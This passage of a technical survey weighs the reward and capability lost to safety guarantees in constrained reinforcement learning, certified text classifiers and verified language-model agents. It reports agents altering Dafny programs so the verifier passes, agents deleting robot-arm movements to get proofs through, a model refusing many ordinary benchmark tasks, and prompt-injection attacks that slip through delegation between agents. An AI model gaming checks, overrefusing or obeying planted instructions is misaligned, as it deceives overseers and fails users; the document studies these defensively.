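A Markov decision process is a mathematical description of a task. It lists the possible states and actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each step and a limit d on the total. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, state the problem in roughly this form:

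> maximise V(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]
>
> subject to C(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here r and c are the reward and cost of taking action aₜ in state sₜ, π is the policy, and E is the average over many runs. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less.

Suppose a constraint limits a policy to an average of 0.5 collisions per run. A policy that has no collisions in 99 runs and 50 in the hundredth satisfies it. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) consider such limits often inappropriate for highly safety-critical uses because they don't guarantee that unsafe events never occur.

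For a small process with known probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy within the limit, and the calculation proves that its average cost is low enough. Larger tasks require learning from experience. Lagrangian methods turn the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called the multiplier:

> maximise V(π) − λ · (C(π) − d)
>
> after each round: λ ← max(0, λ + η · (C(π) − d))

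λ rises when the measured cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. A higher λ makes the agent take fewer risks. The step size η controls how fast λ changes. PPO-Lagrangian applies this method to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular learning algorithm.

At each update, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) searches for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those with a predicted cost within the limit. It considers only policies close to the current one, where its predictions should be fairly accurate. CPO has no penalty weight to adjust.

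Neither method certifies the result. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, point out that Lagrangian methods give no formal guarantee during or after training, and that CPO cannot guarantee safe updates even late in training. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), trained PPO-Lagrangian agents still had a violation rate of 20.8% on a simulated car task, averaged over six runs with 200 test episodes each.

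*SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of planning problems from operations research, also found that several algorithms performed differently after training than during it. CPO and a related method, FOCOPS, met the constraints more reliably than Lagrangian methods that reuse old experience, but their cautious updates limited their reward gains. Some of the reward that CPO appears to give up for safety may therefore be lost to slow learning instead.

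### A bridge and a detour

Suppose a robot can reach its destination over a bridge or by a detour. Taking the bridge earns an average reward of 10, including the trips on which the robot falls, which happens 2% of the time. The detour is safe and earns 8. Without a safety constraint, the robot always takes the bridge.

If the agent takes the bridge on a fraction q of its trips, its average risk per trip is 0.02q and its average reward is 8 + 2q. Limiting the average risk to 1% means q can be at most one half, so the best average reward is 9. A shield that forbids any risk leaves only the detour, and the agent gets a reward of 8.

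The reward lost also depends on the model of the environment. If a cautious engineer estimates the risk of falling at 4%, the same 1% limit allows crossing the bridge on only a quarter of trips.

| Constraint | Trips over the bridge | True risk per trip | Reward | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2% | 10 | 0 |
| Average risk at most 1% | 50% | 1% | 9 | 1 |
| Average risk at most 1%, model assumes 4% | 25% | 0.5% | 8.5 | 1.5 |
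| No risk allowed | 0% | 0% | 8 | 2 |

In the third row, the limit itself reduces the reward by 1, and the cautious model reduces it by another 0.5. A model can also underestimate the risk. If it puts the risk at 1%, the agent takes the bridge every time and earns 10. The guarantee then appears to involve no loss of reward, but the true risk is 2%, twice the limit.

The shadow price of a constraint is the extra reward per unit of extra risk allowed. With a correct model and a limit d of up to 2%, the agent takes the bridge on a share d/0.02 of its trips, so:

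> best reward = 8 + 2 · d/0.02 = 8 + 100d

The shadow price is the slope, which is 100. Each percentage point of permitted risk adds 1 unit of reward, which amounts to 100 units per additional fall. Above 2% the shadow price is zero, because the robot already takes the bridge every time. The robot should always take the detour if a fall does more than 100 units of harm, and always take the bridge if it does less.

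The shadow price is also the value of λ at which the two routes are worth the same to a Lagrangian agent. With the penalty, the bridge is worth 10 − 0.02λ and the detour 8, so they are equal at λ = 100. The agent takes the bridge on every trip when λ is below 100 and the detour when it is above. During training λ can swing around 100, so the average risk over many rounds might be close to 1%. But if training stops when λ is 99, the finished agent always takes the bridge and has twice the permitted risk. Real policies usually change more gradually, but the example shows why a limit that holds on average over training may not hold for the final policy.

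In larger tasks the shadow price usually rises as the limit tightens. Suppose an engineer tosses a coin before each run to choose between the best policies for cost limits of 15 and 35. The average cost is then at most 25, and the average reward is midway between the rewards of the two policies. The best policy for a limit of 25 must do at least as well, so tightening the limit from 25 to 15 loses at least as much reward as loosening it to 35 gains. Tomilin and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian at these three limits and found that tightening lowered the reward by much more than loosening raised it. The shadow price at one limit therefore doesn't reliably predict the shadow price at another.

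### How shields work

A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes the check as a function φ(s, a), which is 1 if a verifier has proved action a safe in state s and 0 otherwise. An action passes only if every state it might lead to is safe and has at least one action that passes. An agent that starts in a verified state can therefore always continue safely.

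Three kinds of shield differ in what happens to an action that fails the check:

- Replacement substitutes a different action, either a random one from the verified set or one from a backup controller, such as braking.
- Projection finds the closest verified action, which means solving: minimise dist(a, a′) subject to φ(s, a′) = 1.
- Masking removes unverified actions before the agent chooses. If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and only the first fails, the other two get 60% and 40%.

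If a robot's policy selects a speed of 5 metres per second and the verifier has approved speeds up to 3, projection sets the speed to 3, while replacement might set it to 1.4 or stop the robot.

The proof requires a model that covers everything the real system might do, including disturbances and measurement errors. The verifier can also fail to approve a safe action, just as a weak verifier fails to certify a robust image classifier. Krasowski and colleagues warn that with an overly conservative check, the agent might do only trivial things, such as standing at the side of the road forever. They also write that provably safe methods have no trade-off between safety and performance, because safety always comes first. But putting safety first still lowers reward by 2 units in the bridge example.

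Shields can also allow limited risk. The shield in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) gives the agent a risk budget to divide among the places it might go next. The budget for a place can't be lower than the smallest risk achievable from there. On the bridge task with a 1% limit, the agent could assign 2% to the bridge and 0% to the detour and take each half the time, since the average is 1%. This agent earns 9, the same as the best policy under the average limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that, as the risk estimates become exact, the best policy inside their shield comes arbitrarily close to the best policy that meets the limit. In principle, then, the shield reduces reward no more than the limit itself does.

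### Provably safe methods on a pendulum and a quadrotor

Krasowski and colleagues compared shields on two control tasks: balancing a pendulum and keeping a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) hovering at one point. They trained five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. The table shows results for four of the algorithms on the quadrotor task. Rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better. The intervention rate is the share of steps on which the shield changed the agent's action.

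| Algorithm | No shield: reward | No shield: violations | Random replacement: reward | Interventions | Projection: reward | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.90 | 95% | −0.19 | 12% | −0.25 | 26% |
| SAC | −0.88 | 96% | −0.15 | 5% | −0.20 | 52% |
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | 94% | −0.39 | 23% | −0.31 | 47% |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | 0% | −0.13 | 2% | −0.34 | 46% |

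No shielded agent violated the constraint. TD3 scored −0.19 with random replacement and −0.90 without a shield, a difference of 0.71. SAC and continuous PPO also scored higher with the shield, but the unshielded versions of all three agents had barely learned the task. Discrete PPO scored −0.11 without a shield and had a recorded violation rate of zero, which shows that an agent could fly well and safely without one. Shielded TD3 scored 0.08 lower than that agent.

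The same guarantee can reduce reward by quite different amounts depending on what the agent learns from an intervention. Shielded PPO with discrete actions and random replacement scored −0.11 when each intervention carried a small penalty, the same as the unshielded agent. It scored −0.13 with no penalty, and −0.42 when the training data recorded the replacement action as the agent's own choice. PPO is designed to learn from data generated by its current policy, so recording replacement actions as the agent's own distorts its updates.

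On the pendulum, TD3 and the fifth algorithm, DQN, both scored −0.07, whether they had no shield or used random replacement. After training, the agents had recorded violation rates of zero even without a shield, so the shield had no violations left to prevent.

Percentages would be misleading here because rewards have no natural zero. A fall from −0.11 to −0.13 is an 18% loss. Adding 1 to every score would not change the task, but the same fall would then be from 0.89 to 0.87, a loss of about 2%.

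### Probabilistic shielding and ProSh

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall tested their shield on simple games and a data-streaming task, and compared it with PPO, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. In two of the games, the agent crosses a 20-by-20 grid containing lava. It doesn't move as intended 4% of the time, and it is allowed at most a 1% chance of falling into the lava. The largest test, a version of Pacman, had more than 100,000 states even without counting the coins, which don't affect safety.

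The shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout training in every task. In the lava games and two games with bombs, it reached or almost reached the maximum reward of 1. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO seemed to learn the constraint but failed to optimise the reward.

In the lava games, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the far side by any route, so taking a safe detour doesn't lower its score. Unshielded PPO learned the risky straight path almost at once, while the shielded agent took much longer to find a safe way across. If the reward counted travel time, the shielded agent's final score would also be lower. In the streaming task, safety does conflict with reward, because the agent may refill its buffer quickly only a limited number of times. The shielded agent's reward improved but stayed below zero, the best possible score.

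The comparison with the other constrained methods favours the shield, which received the exact probabilities relevant to safety, while PPO-Lagrangian and CPO had to learn them by falling into lava. PPO-Lagrangian also started with λ = 10. If an unsafe step has a cost of 1 and the reward for success is at most 1, any route with more than a 10% risk of an unsafe step scores worse than standing still. An untrained agent may well exceed that risk and so learn to stay put.

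To check whether the limits were too tight, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues loosened them to 50%. CPO then found the best policy in two tasks while roughly meeting the limit, though much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian failed to converge in either task, and neither method converged within a million steps in the other environments tested.

ProSh removes the need for a known model. It learns a cost critic, a network that estimates the lowest future cost after each action, and uses these estimates to adjust the probabilities of the agent's actions. If the critic's largest error is Δ, the expected cost is at most:

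> budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and a critic error of 0.1, the second term is 20. An agent with a budget of 10 could have an expected cost of 30 and still satisfy the theorem's bound. Nobody certifies the critic's error in a large task, so ProSh's guarantee is much weaker than one based on a verified model.

Goodall and Belardinelli designed a shield that hands control to a backup policy when the agent's chosen action is too risky. If the developer knows the environment's exact probabilities, this shield keeps the risk within a set limit from the start of training. If the agent has to estimate the probabilities from experience, the guarantee is only statistical. In large tasks, where a neural network predicts what will happen next, the guarantee holds only if those predictions are well calibrated.

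Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each. On the running task HalfCheetah, ProSh kept within its safety limit and earned more reward than CPO, FOCOPS and PPO-Sauté, a method that tracks the remaining safety budget. On Hopper, PPO-Sauté also kept within the limit and earned more than ProSh. On two tasks in which a robot must reach a goal among hazards, ProSh earned less than CPO and FOCOPS, but both of those methods broke the limit. These comparisons help in choosing among constrained methods, but they don't measure how much reward is lost to the guarantee, because the experiments included no unconstrained agent.

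### Safety Gym and a recent re-evaluation

Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym in 2019. Its tasks, such as driving a simulated robot to a goal while avoiding hazards, became a common way to compare constrained agents. A successor, Safety-Gymnasium, followed in 2023.

In a recent re-evaluation, Tomilin and colleagues built eight tasks, half of them based on Safety-Gymnasium, with three difficulty levels each. They trained seven constrained methods and ordinary PPO for 500 million steps with ten seeds, and called an agent safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. The table shows five of the eight methods. A win means the highest reward among the safe agents.

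| Method | Wins (24 tasks) | Safe, level 1 | Safe, level 2 | Safe, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 2 | 25% | 12% | 0% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 75% | 88% | 88% |
| P3O | 8 | 62% | 75% | 75% |
| CRPO | 3 | 75% | 62% | 38% |

PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in every task at the two harder levels but won none of them. P3O, which raises its penalty as violations continue, won the most tasks but broke the limit in about three out of ten. Using the method with the highest reward to estimate how much reward is given up for safety would therefore produce too low a figure. Using the most reliable method would probably produce too high a figure, since another safe agent earned more in many tasks.

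The loss in reward can be small when the agent has room to go around the hazards. In one example episode of the easiest goal task, CRPO avoided most hazards and reached 31 goals, while unconstrained PPO drove straight through them and reached 33.

A method can also satisfy a constraint at the end of training after violating it many times earlier. On a task that limits how fast a simulated humanoid may run, every method was within the limit by the end, but all except FOCOPS had exceeded it during training. P3O's average excess was larger than the entire cost budget. A comparison of final scores leaves out these violations, which a hard shield would have prevented.

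### When safety looks free

A constraint can't raise the best achievable reward, because an unconstrained agent may follow any policy that a constrained agent can follow. The constraint can leave that reward unchanged, but if the constrained agent earns more than the unconstrained one, the difference must come from how the agents learned or what information they received.

Sometimes the task already rewards safe behaviour. The quadrotor in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark earns the most reward by hovering at its target, which is inside the safe region, so the reward and the shield both push it towards the same place. Many real tasks instead reward riskier behaviour. For example, a delivery vehicle that drives faster arrives sooner but has more trouble avoiding a collision.

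The cost limit may also be too loose to constrain the agent. Even unconstrained PPO stayed within the limit in Tomilin and colleagues' easiest versions of two tasks, in which a humanoid moves under a low ceiling and a two-legged walker avoids hazards. Any difference in reward between the methods on these versions comes from how well they learned. In the easiest speed-limit tasks, the limit equals the speed an unconstrained agent reaches, while in the hardest it is half that speed. The designers' choice of limit largely determines how much reward the constraint can take away.

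An agent's violation rate measures how demanding a constraint is for that agent only. On the low-ceiling task, unconstrained PPO met the limit but unconstrained SAC broke it. With a constraint added, the SAC-based agent earned a reward of 4,988 and the PPO-based one 2,719. PPO probably stayed under the ceiling partly because it had not learned the task very well. A better unconstrained agent might earn more and violate the limit more often, and both would make the guarantee appear to sacrifice more reward.

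Episodes that end early can distort the comparison further. Suppose an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and a reckless agent earns 1 per step but crashes after 400 steps on average. A careful agent earns 0.7 per step and never crashes. The careful agent scores 700 and the reckless agent scores 400, so safety appears to add 300 points. The score is fair if a crash would end the robot's work in practice, but a well-trained unconstrained agent would have learned to slow down too. The reckless agent may also look safe under a limit on total cost, because it crashes before it can accumulate much cost.

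The shield can also contain knowledge that its developers don't count as a resource. Krasowski and colleagues used the quadrotor's equations of motion to calculate its safe region in advance, and the same calculation produced a backup controller that keeps the drone inside that region. The unshielded agents started with neither. As with a pretrained denoiser in image classification, a strict comparison would give the unshielded agents the same help, for example by letting them practise in a simulator built from those equations.

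### Tuning and random seeds

Whether a constrained method learns the task at all can depend on its settings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) reports results for a PPO-Lagrangian agent on a large map at four values of the multiplier's step size, η. Each result is an average over three seeds.

| Step size η | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 0.607 | 0.405 | 0.203 | 0.000 |

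The rewards of 0.405 and 0.203 are two-thirds and one-third of 0.607. These ratios and the reported standard errors fit a simpler explanation than a gradual loss of reward, which is that three, two, one and none of the three runs solved the task. A researcher who tried only η = 0.15 would conclude that the constraint removes all the reward.

Settings unrelated to safety can matter just as much. PPO's clipping parameter limits how far the policy can change in one update. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1 on a task in which a robot pushes a block, the rewards of three constrained methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81. If the unconstrained score stayed fixed, the reward apparently lost to the constraint would fall by around 50 points, so a fair comparison would also try the lower setting on the unconstrained agent.

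Random variation is much larger in reinforcement learning than in image classification. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the average score by about 90% of that average with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Small samples can also understate the variation. On two tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from twenty because the early runs happened to have similar scores. The ProSh experiments used three seeds, so modest differences in reward between methods may be due to chance.

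Testing two agents on the same starting positions would remove some of this noise, but not every simulator allows it. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* notes that Bullet Safety-Gym, another common benchmark, doesn't reproduce its starting states from a given seed, so each agent faces different random episodes.

### Can a shield speed up learning?

Defenders of shields reply that shielding can increase reward in practice, because a shielded agent spends less time on unproductive actions. Krasowski and colleagues found that their shielded agents learned about as fast as the unshielded ones or faster, and performed better early in training. They suggest that having fewer actions to explore helps. Their survey also reports that a projection method by Cheng and colleagues learned faster than ordinary reinforcement learning on a pendulum and a car-following task.

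The effect is not universal. The probabilistic shield slowed learning slightly in most of its tests and considerably in the lava games. The agent also has to manage the shield's risk budget, and the safe route was harder to find than the risky one. Krasowski and colleagues also note that an unshielded agent may learn useful things about the environment from unsafe actions.

The measured loss of reward therefore depends on when training stops. A shield that speeds up learning may give higher rewards than an unconstrained agent gets after 10,000 steps but lower ones after ten million, once the unconstrained agent has learned to gain reward from actions the shield forbids. A developer who can afford only the shorter training run would still benefit from the early advantage.

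On a physical robot, the longer run may not be possible without a shield, because each crash during training can destroy the machine. In that case, it is more useful to compare the shielded agent with a hand-written controller than with an unconstrained agent that the developer could not have trained.

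## What does a guarantee cost language models and agents?

The methods that certify small image classifiers don't scale to large language models, so researchers have recently been proving properties of the software around the model instead. A proof might cover the program that calls the model, the tools the model can use, or the form of its answers. The measured change in capability ranges from a loss of 54 percentage points to an apparent gain of 12, depending on the design and the comparison.

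### Why researchers don't certify the whole model

The transformers in the 2026 verification competition had only two or three layers, while large language models have dozens of layers and billions of parameters. A language model also reads back each word it writes before choosing the next, so any slack in the bounds carries over into later words. In *SEVerA*, Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026) call full verification of programs that depend on such models computationally intractable.

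Even with a fast enough verifier, someone would have to write down what to prove. A small change to a photograph can be defined as a number of brightness steps, but nobody has a comparable formula for whether two requests mean the same thing or whether an answer does no harm.

### Certified training on film reviews

Certified training works on very small text models. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, trained two-layer networks to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Their specification lets an attacker replace every word in a review with any of up to eight near-synonyms. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, so they draw a box around the numbers for a word and its synonyms, then apply interval bound propagation as for images. Tighter methods are slow even at this size. For one Mamba network, which reads a text word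 by word and keeps a fixed-size memory, a method called CROWN finished on only 5 of 30 short reviews, with half an hour allowed per bound.

The table shows results for another design, called S4D-type. With ordinary training it averaged 85.3% clean accuracy.

| Certified training | Clean (%) | Certified (%) | Price in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early schedule, run 1 | 78.5 | 44.0 | 6.8 |
| Early schedule, run 2 | 54.0 | 50.5 | 31.3 |
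| Early schedule, run 3 | 66.0 | 38.5 | 19.3 |
| Later schedule, average of three runs | 81.3 | 72.4 | 4.0 |

Run 2 had collapsed, giving nearly every review the same label. Such a network is right about half the time and is very easy to certify, so run 2 has the highest certified accuracy of the three early runs. Leaving it out would reduce the average accuracy loss under the early schedule from 19.1 points to 13.1. One Mamba run collapsed similarly, and two older designs, LSTM and GRU, gave every review the same label.

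The later schedule was more than twice as long and enlarged the boxes steadily from the start, so most of the early loss was avoidable. The remaining 4 points are uncertain because the 95% interval for the later schedule's average clean accuracy is 75.7% to 86.9%.

The problem returned when Xie and Alanwar trained networks for a stronger guarantee, that the answer stays the same when any number of copies of an attacked passage come before the review. Their Mamba networks kept 99% of their certificates under this requirement, but two of the three runs fell below 78% clean accuracy. One of those two, at 65.2%, gave answers that barely depended on the review, yet it passed the study's test for collapse.

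### Contracts on each model call

SEVerA leaves the language model unverified and attaches a contract to each call. The contract states what must be true of the output if the input meets certain conditions. A checker tests the model's answer and, if it fails, sends the reason back to the model, which may try up to five times. If every attempt fails, a fallback program supplies the answer. The fallback doesn't use the model, and a verifier has proved that it meets the contract. The contract therefore holds whatever the model's weights are, so the verifier can use it to prove that the whole agent meets its specification.

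In one task, the agent receives a program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and has to add the hints the verifier needs to prove the program correct. The contract allows the agent to add hints but not to change the program. The fallback returns the program untouched, which is safe but usually leaves the verifier without the hints it needs.

Banerjee and colleagues compared agents built with and without these constraints on two sets of Dafny programs and on customer-service tasks where the agent must follow company rules, such as those on refunds.

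| Task | Unconstrained, all successes (%) | Unconstrained, valid successes (%) | Unconstrained, violations (%) | With contracts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 88.9 | 84.8 | 5.1 | 97.0 |
| DafnyBench | 84.8 | 79.2 | 7.9 | 89.1 |
| Retail service | 49.4 | not listed | 10.3 | 53.6 |
| Airline service | 44.7 | not listed | 25.5 | 52.6 |

The first two columns differ because an agent can get a program past the verifier by altering it, for instance by changing a variable's starting value. The verifier then proves a different program correct. Such changes inflated the unconstrained agent's scores by 4.1 and 5.6 points. The constrained agent scores higher even than the inflated figures, so here the inflation only makes its gain look smaller. But if the constrained agent had reached only 86% on HumanEvalDafny, comparing it with the raw 88.9% would have shown a loss of 2.9 points, even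 though it had solved more of the original programs than the unconstrained agent.

The results don't show that the constraint itself made the agents more capable. The model that designed the unconstrained agents never saw the specification, while the one that designed the constrained agents could use it to build components for particular failures, such as a detector for duplicate actions. A fairer baseline would get the same rules without enforcement. The airline gain is also only three tasks out of 38.

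The measured loss in capability also depends on which constrained agent researchers test. Agent-C, a hand-built agent that enforces the same rules with the same underlying model, passed 42.2% of the retail tasks and 39.4% of the airline tasks. Both figures are below those of the unconstrained agents, so a researcher who tested only Agent-C would have reported a loss of 5 to 7 percentage points.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that a compliant agent can always score at least as well as the bare model if a verified fallback exists and every output that breaks the rules scores lower than every output that obeys them. They prove this by replacing each rule-breaking output with the fallback's. The scoring assumption is strong. If the score were customer satisfaction, an agent that granted forbidden refunds might well score higher. On formula-finding tasks, the search for a verified program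 failed in 2 of 35 cases, so those cases produced no agent.

### When the specification leaves something out

Wu, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *MAGS*, apply proofs to the programs that coding agents write. People first write the basic safety rules for a domain. Language models then use the official documentation for each software command to describe what it does, and people check a sample of these descriptions. The rules and descriptions are then fixed, so an agent can't weaken them to make a program pass. Other agents translate each program into Dafny, repair it until the verifier accepts it, and compile it back.

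| Domain | Verified | Passed a separate safety check | Kept its function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics-processor code | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Terminal scripts | 100 of 100 | 82 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Robot-arm control | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20, later 11 of 20 |

All 220 programs have a proof, but 18 of the terminal scripts failed security tests that the agents had never seen. Most of these failures involved privileged access or several processes running at once, which the command descriptions did not fully cover. For example, a description might state what a command does to a file but not which users may run it, so a script can have a correct proof and still be unsafe. Wu and colleagues list no results for the original scripts on these tests, so it is unclear how many of the 82 were safe to begin with.

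The terminal scripts seem to have lost no capability, perhaps partly because the specification required too little of them. The evidence that they lost none is also limited to ten tests per program.

In robotics, the specification made movement hard to prove safe, so the agents repaired the programs by removing the problematic movements. The resulting robot arms avoided collisions but did not do their tasks. The first two columns of the table, read alone, would make robotics look like a complete success. Telling the agents to preserve a simple definition of success restored 11 of the 20 programs.

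### Separating instructions from data

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that an agent may read, such as an email or web page. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps such text away from the model that makes decisions. That model receives only the user's request and writes a program that specifies which tools to use and when. A second model reads the untrusted text, for example to summarise it, but has no tools. Planted text can distort the summary and affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new step.

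*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that this guarantee can fail when agents delegate to each other, even if each one uses CaMeL. The first agent may put untrusted text into its instructions to the second, which then treats that text as a request from its user. The paper's extension, multi-CaMeL, restores the guarantee by sending instructions and data through separate channels.

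The researchers measured how often agents completed ordinary tasks when not under attack. AssetOpsBench covers industrial maintenance, such as finding the sensors that would reveal an overheating compressor. MultiAgentDojo covers office work, banking and travel. They calculated the loss in capability by comparing multi-CaMeL with a system that had no guarantee.

| Model | AssetOpsBench, no guarantee (%) | CaMeL in each agent (%) | Multi-CaMeL (%) | Price in points | MultiAgentDojo, no guarantee (%) | Multi-CaMeL (%) | Price in points |
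|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 67.9 | 20.5 | 69.1 | 52.6 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 8.0 | 86.6 | 66.0 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 48.2 | 33.0 | 78.4 | 24.7 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 55.4 | 50.9 | 25.0 | 76.3 | 26.8 | 49.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3 | 20.5 | 26.8 | 37.5 | 27.8 | 7.2 | 20.6 |

Most of the failures happen because the first model has to write its program before it sees any data. An ordinary agent can look elsewhere after an unexpected result, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for that result. In some maintenance tasks, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued without accounting for the different dates.

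Stronger models tend to lose less, presumably because they write programs that anticipate more. The pattern is weak, since Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 start with nearly the same score on AssetOpsBench but lose very different amounts. Claude Fable 5 refused many of the MultiAgentDojo tasks, and it lost 6.7 points on the 45 tasks without a refusal. GPT-5.5 and Flash-Lite both lose 20.6 points on MultiAgentDojo, but that is a quarter of the tasks GPT-5.5 could do without the guarantee and three-quarters of those Flash-Lite could do.

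GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attack attempts in the benchmark without any guarantee, so the design did not measurably improve its security. It does, however, protect the model against attacks outside the benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every leading model tested.

### Adding rules about where data may go

These tests ran with no security policies switched on, so the guarantee covered which tools the agents used and not what information they sent. Policies on information flow close that gap, for example by forbidding the agent to send private data to an outsider, and they usually cost more:

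- *SPA* (2026) reports that task success on AgentDojo, the single-agent benchmark behind MultiAgentDojo, fell from 53.0% to 29.0% with information-flow control. The rate of successful attacks fell from 0.4% to zero.
- *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) cites a system called TypeGuard that completed 15 of 21 workplace-messaging tasks without policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.
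- *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) enforced two policies with the same software. Success was 62.5% under a policy based on where data came from, and 33.2% under one that also blocks important actions once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. It was 83.7% with only the benchmark's built-in defence.

Some of this loss would remain even with a perfect agent. TypeGuard's developers observed that many of the benchmark's tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list on a web page. The agent can succeed only by following instructions from the page, which the policy forbids. Unlike the altered Dafny programs, these are real successes that the user wanted, so losing them counts as lost capability. Better proof methods won't recover them, because the policy itself rules them out. *The Limits of Information-Flow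 Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) studied how the arrangement of agents and tools affects the loss, and found that reorganising the system helps only up to a point.

An agent can complete tasks that its policy would otherwise block if a person approves them. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), an agent with information-flow control requests approval only when an action fails a policy check. Such agents completed as many tasks as a basic agent without the control and needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer approvals. They still require human attention, and safety depends partly on whether people approve the right requests.

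### Confining the cost to risky actions

If only a few of an agent's actions could do severe harm, a developer might pay for guarantees on those alone. Suppose a guarded action costs m times as much as an ordinary one, and a share f of all actions is guarded:

> average cost = 1 + f · (m − 1)

With m = 100 and f = 0.001, the average cost is 1.099, an increase of about 10%. MAGS costs about $9 per program, so verifying one program in a thousand would add about a cent to the average cost per program. On this view, even a very expensive guarantee could survive commercial competition.

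The calculation assumes that someone can recognise the risky actions. Suppose a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It then flags about 1.1% of all actions, most of them harmless, and the average cost more than doubles. One risky action in twenty still goes unguarded. The proof also doesn't cover the detector, so the whole system is only as safe as the detector.

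A harmful action is hard to recognise when it looks like an ordinary one, as when a payment to a thief looks like a payment to a landlord. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes 14 cases, 78% of those it analysed, in which the attack used the same type of action as the user's own task. A developer can avoid judging each case by guarding every use of a dangerous tool, for example by letting only a verified component make payments. This works well if the dangerous tools are few and known in advance, but less well if harm can come from a series of steps that each look harmless, such as reading a private file and later posting a summary of it.

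Averaging also treats lost capability like money or computing time, even though the loss falls on the guarded tasks themselves. If one task in a thousand is guarded and the agent fails 20 percentage points more often on those tasks, average success falls by only 0.02 points, but all the extra failures are in the tasks where mistakes matter most. The robot arm results in MAGS suggest that the loss there could be large, because the agents removed the movements that were hardest to prove safe.

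## What does a certificate leave out, and what does it cost besides accuracy?

Besides losing accuracy, a developer has to pay for training and verification, and a system that certifies each answer may be slow or may refuse to answer. The guarantee covers only the changes named in the specification, and it usually assumes that the network computes without rounding.

### Training and verification time

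Certified training can be faster than adversarial training. According to Mao and colleagues, a training step with IBP takes about twice as long as an ordinary one, because it computes a lower and an upper bound for every value. Adversarial training runs the network again for each step of its attack. The table gives the times they report for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 on one graphics processor.

| Training method | Training (hours) | Verifying the test set (hours) |
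|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 7.8 | – |
| EDAC (adversarial) | 36 | – |
| IBP | 3.3 | 36 |
| SABR | 6.7 | 44 |
| MTL-IBP | 10 | 75 |
| TAPS | 31 | 31 |

Most of the computing time therefore goes into the proofs. The more accurate networks also tend to take longer to verify. On the networks that Kaulen and colleagues retuned, a complete verifier took an average of 47 seconds per photograph for MTL-IBP and 7 seconds for plain IBP.

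Searching for good settings multiplies these times. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the 300 trials took 237 hours, and verifying the best networks took another 1,311, or about five and a half days for each of roughly ten networks. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit from 1,000 seconds per photograph to 100, verification time fell to 208 hours and the front stayed almost the same. They describe such savings as more than tenfold, but these figures give a factor of about six. The 84% of verification time spent beyond the first 100 seconds per photograph had produced a small gain in certified accuracy. They recommend designing training methods that produce networks needing less computation to verify, partly because the current demands may shut out research groups without large computing facilities.

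### Certifying answers in use

A certified accuracy of 64% describes the photographs in a test set, which researchers verify once. It predicts certified accuracy on new photographs only if they come from a similar source, and it doesn't certify any particular one. Certifying a new photograph requires running the verifier again, and a 47-second wait might be acceptable for a medical scan but not for a car's camera.

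Lipschitz certificates are much faster. Murray's certifier takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-time calculation that takes at most a few minutes for each network.

Randomized smoothing is slow because it runs the network many times for each certified input, usually 10,000 to 100,000 times according to Lin and colleagues. If each run takes a millisecond and a processor does them one at a time, a certificate takes 10 to 100 seconds. The runs are independent, so a data centre can shorten the wait by spreading them over many processors, though the total computation stays the same. A small robot has no spare processors.

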